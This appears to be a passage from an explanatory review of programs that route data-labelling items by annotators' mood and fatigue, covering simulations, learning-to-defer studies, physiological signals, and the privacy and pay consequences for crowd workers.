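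The table applies the rules to three invented annotators, reading the percentages as percentage points and ignoring differences between labels.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Mood compared with own average | 2 points lower | The same | 1 point higher |
| Recent labels | 95 | 10 | 60 |
| Change for mood | −12 | 0 | +6 |
| Change for fatigue | −6 | 0 | −2 |
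| Expected accuracy now | 57% | 65% | 74% |

Ana has passed three fatigue thresholds, at 50, 70 and 90 labels, so her expected accuracy is 75 − 12 − 6 = 57%. The recommender gives the item to Cara, whereas a program that ranked people by past accuracy would give it to Ana.

Mortágua ran the program on five public datasets, including wine ratings, Titanic survival and images of handwritten digits. The table shows how much the full recommender outperformed two simpler ones.

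| Compared with | Loss per fatigue level | Correct labels | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy only | 2% | 36.78% more | 2.49% better |
| Past accuracy only | 4% | 42.34% more | 3.65% better |
| Past accuracy and mood | 2% | 15.93% more | 0.96% better |
| Past accuracy and mood | 4% | 24.4% more | 1.86% better |

The labels improved far more than the models trained on them. One reason is that some tasks were easy, such as the breast cancer data, on which the model was more than 95% accurate from the start, whoever labelled the items. On the wine data, where models were right only about half the time, the gains over past accuracy were larger, at 3.33% and 5.03%. Models can also tolerate many random errors in their labels, and a simulation that decides by chance whether each label is right produces mostly random errors.

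### What the simulation assumes

The recommender predicts errors with the same rules that the simulation uses to produce them. A simulated annotator loses 6% for each point of low mood, and the recommender subtracts the same amount. It is also given everyone's exact mood. Mortágua calls the result "expected" for this reason. The experiment shows that the recommender can use mood and fatigue if they work as assumed, but it is not evidence that they do.

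Mortágua found no measurements of how fatigue affects labelling, so the 2%, the 4% and the thresholds are guesses. The mood figure is slightly better supported. In two experiments that tried to make people happier, participants became about 8% more productive at adding numbers for each point their happiness rose. Mortágua reduced this to 6% because productivity includes speed as well as accuracy.

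Adding numbers is a different task from labelling, and the direct evidence that mood affects labels is weak. The assumed effect is also large enough to dominate the ranking. The simulated annotators' average accuracies typically differ from the group average by 7 points, so a mood score that is two points low outweighs most differences in skill.

The simulation also changes people's moods over the day according to whether they are "Lions", "Bears", "Wolves" or "Dolphins". These types come from *The Power of When* (2016), a popular book by the sleep specialist Michael Breus. They are a weak basis for predicting how accurate someone will be at a given time of day, although research supports the broader idea that people differ in when they are most alert.

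The timetable also contains a mistake. The thesis divides each day into three periods of 204 labels but gives the daily total as 816. Three periods make 612, which also fits the thesis's statement that a full run of 1,224 labels covers two days.

The comparison with past accuracy is a more serious problem. If 30 people shared the 408 labels in two periods equally, each would give about 14, well below the first fatigue threshold of 50. Fatigue matters in the simulation only because the program keeps choosing the same few people. Someone who labelled everything for two periods would pass 18 thresholds and lose 36 points, or 72 in the harsher version.

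A limit on labels per person would prevent this without measuring anyone's state. With 30 annotators whose accuracy averages 75% and typically varies by 7 points from person to person, the best nine would average about 83%. If those nine shared the work, each would give about 45 labels over two periods, which is below the first threshold. Mortágua did not test such a limit, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from tracking mood and fatigue and how much from no longer overloading the best people.

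### Handing items to a model when people tire

Other programs learn when a model should leave a decision to a human expert, an approach called learning to defer. Ideally, the person labels an item whenever they are at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model has an 85% chance of being right, a fresh annotator who is 90% accurate should label the item, but the model should label it once the annotator's accuracy has dropped to 80%.

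Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a program that divides items between a person and a model. It plans ahead because each item it gives the person makes them more tired for later ones. In their simulation, people warm up, reach a peak and then decline. Every item adds the same amount of fatigue, and nobody recovers before the session ends. The program was more accurate than four existing methods however the work was divided.

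The simulated people tire quickly. In the version with 200 images of everyday things, their accuracy peaks between 80% and 100%, then falls towards a minimum of 40% to 50%. It has fallen about halfway to that minimum after only 50 to 100 images.

Real workers who labelled 200 images lost much less accuracy. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined records of 2,571 crowd workers who sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, trucks and ships. Only 18 of them, or 0.7%, were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. Several of the 18 failed many attention checks and seemed to be answering at random for most of the session. The task was easy, with an average accuracy of about 95%, and harder or longer work might tire people more.

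Mou and colleagues then ran the closest thing to a test with real annotators. From the 18 workers, they chose three whose accuracy had changed in different ways. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, one had a brief lapse and recovered, and one declined more gradually and partly recovered. For each worker, they trained a program on simulated answers that followed that worker's accuracy over the session. They then replayed the worker's 200 real answers and let the program choose between the worker and an image classifier.

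| Worker | Gain over a program that ignores time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline | 3.8 points | 1.7 to 6.0 |
| Brief lapse | 1.8 points | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| Gradual decline | 0.8 points | Not significant |

The answers were real, but the researchers tested the program on the same session from which it had learned when each worker's accuracy would drop. No project would have this advantage, because a client cannot know in advance that someone will lose concentration around the hundredth image.

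Further simulations suggest that this knowledge accounted for most of the gain. When the researchers removed the program's information about whether the worker's earlier answers had been right, the system lost at most 0.36 points. When they added a temporary 15-point drop that had not occurred in the program's training, that information improved the result by up to 0.58 points, so the program could adjust to unexpected changes, but only slightly.

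Knowing that a person is tired does not change who should do the work if they are still more accurate than the alternative. This happened in a separate test on chest X-rays. The researchers took the pattern of a radiologist's working week from a study of 117,402 reports and scaled it to a realistic range of accuracy. The resulting changes in accuracy were too small to affect whether the radiologist or the model should read an image, so the researchers enlarged the changes within each day three- or sixfold to compare the methods.

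### Pupils, heartbeats and clicks

A program that assigns work by annotators' current state must measure that state. Mortágua suggests that pupil size and heart-rate variability (small changes in the time between heartbeats) could replace people's own reports. Researchers already study such signals in other settings. For example, *Signals of Success and Struggle* (2026) looks for physiological signs of how well people will perform on tasks of varying complexity. But nobody seems to have used such signals to decide which annotator gets the next item.

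Pupil size and heart rhythm are hard to use in practice as signs of an annotator's state. Pupils respond to light, so a dark photograph after a bright one changes their size however tired the viewer is. Heart rhythms change with coffee, posture and worry. Most crowd workers also use their own computers at home, where a project can't control the lighting or supply the equipment.

Annotators usually click a button or press a single key, so there is little typing to analyse, but labelling software can record other signs without extra effort, such as pauses, mouse movements and the labels themselves. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) found that people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour, and proposes that labelling tools detect such behaviour.

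In the Setswana project, Abdulmumin and colleagues measured the average length of runs of identical labels and counted runs of five or more. These long runs became more common from the fifth batch, mainly for two of the three students.

This measure would often flag individual annotators wrongly. If labels came in random order and in the same proportions as in the finished dataset, a careful annotator's batch of 500 tweets would contain about eight such runs by chance. Working speed is also ambiguous, as the careful group in Chang and colleagues' experiment showed on the hardest images.

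Any of these signals would also have to predict errors better than the time since someone's last break, which is easy to record and reveals little about the person. A useful test would follow the same people through long sessions that included items with known answers, and check whether pupil size, heart rhythm or clicking patterns improved on predictions from time alone.

### Privacy, consent and lost pay

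Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use a record of someone's accuracy over time to monitor them. They recommend using such records only to decide who handles each item. Records of mood or heart rhythm are more sensitive, because they can reveal illness, pregnancy or trouble at home.

Platforms already record when people work and how often they are right. A program that uses only those records collects no new data, but it does make a new inference, and a manager could use "this person tires quickly" when deciding whom to hire. Software could limit this risk by analysing the signals on the annotator's own computer and suggesting a break, without sending anything to the client. Such software could not be used to choose between annotators, but it could still help a tired person to stop.

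Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count physical states such as fatigue as emotions, so a fatigue sensor may still be legal.

Consent means little if people who refuse lose the job. Few people who depend on platform work for their income would refuse a sensor. A fairer arrangement would offer those who refuse the same work at the same pay. But tired people might be the most likely to refuse, and the program would then miss many of the people it was meant to find.

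The most immediate harm is lost income. If a program sends a worker who earns $15 an hour home after six hours of an eight-hour shift, the worker loses $30, a quarter of the day's pay. Someone with depression, chronic pain or a new baby would be tired or low more often and so would lose more pay, even if their labels were as good as anyone else's.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators are tired, and a sensor detects 80% of tired people but also flags 10% of alert ones. It will flag 8 tired people and 9 alert ones, so just over half of those who lose work will have been alert.

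Linking pay to mood would also spoil the measurement, because people would learn which answer brings them work. In Mortágua's scheme, reporting a mood three points above their average raises an annotator's expected accuracy by 18 points. Sensor readings are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but collecting them intrudes more on annotators' privacy.

Supporters can reply that tired people benefit from stopping, especially if they are reading threats or abuse. That is a good argument for rest, but it does not justify cutting the worker's pay. If the sensor flagged 17 of 100 people every hour and each got a paid ten-minute break, the breaks would add less than 3% to the wage bill. People would then have less reason to hide their tiredness, and after a false alarm the client would pay for a ten-minute break instead of the worker losing pay for the rest of the shift.

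Mou and colleagues point out that people check fewer cases when a model does the work, which is dangerous if the model is wrong. They argue that experts should be able to overrule it. An annotator who feels alert could then keep an item that the model would have taken away.
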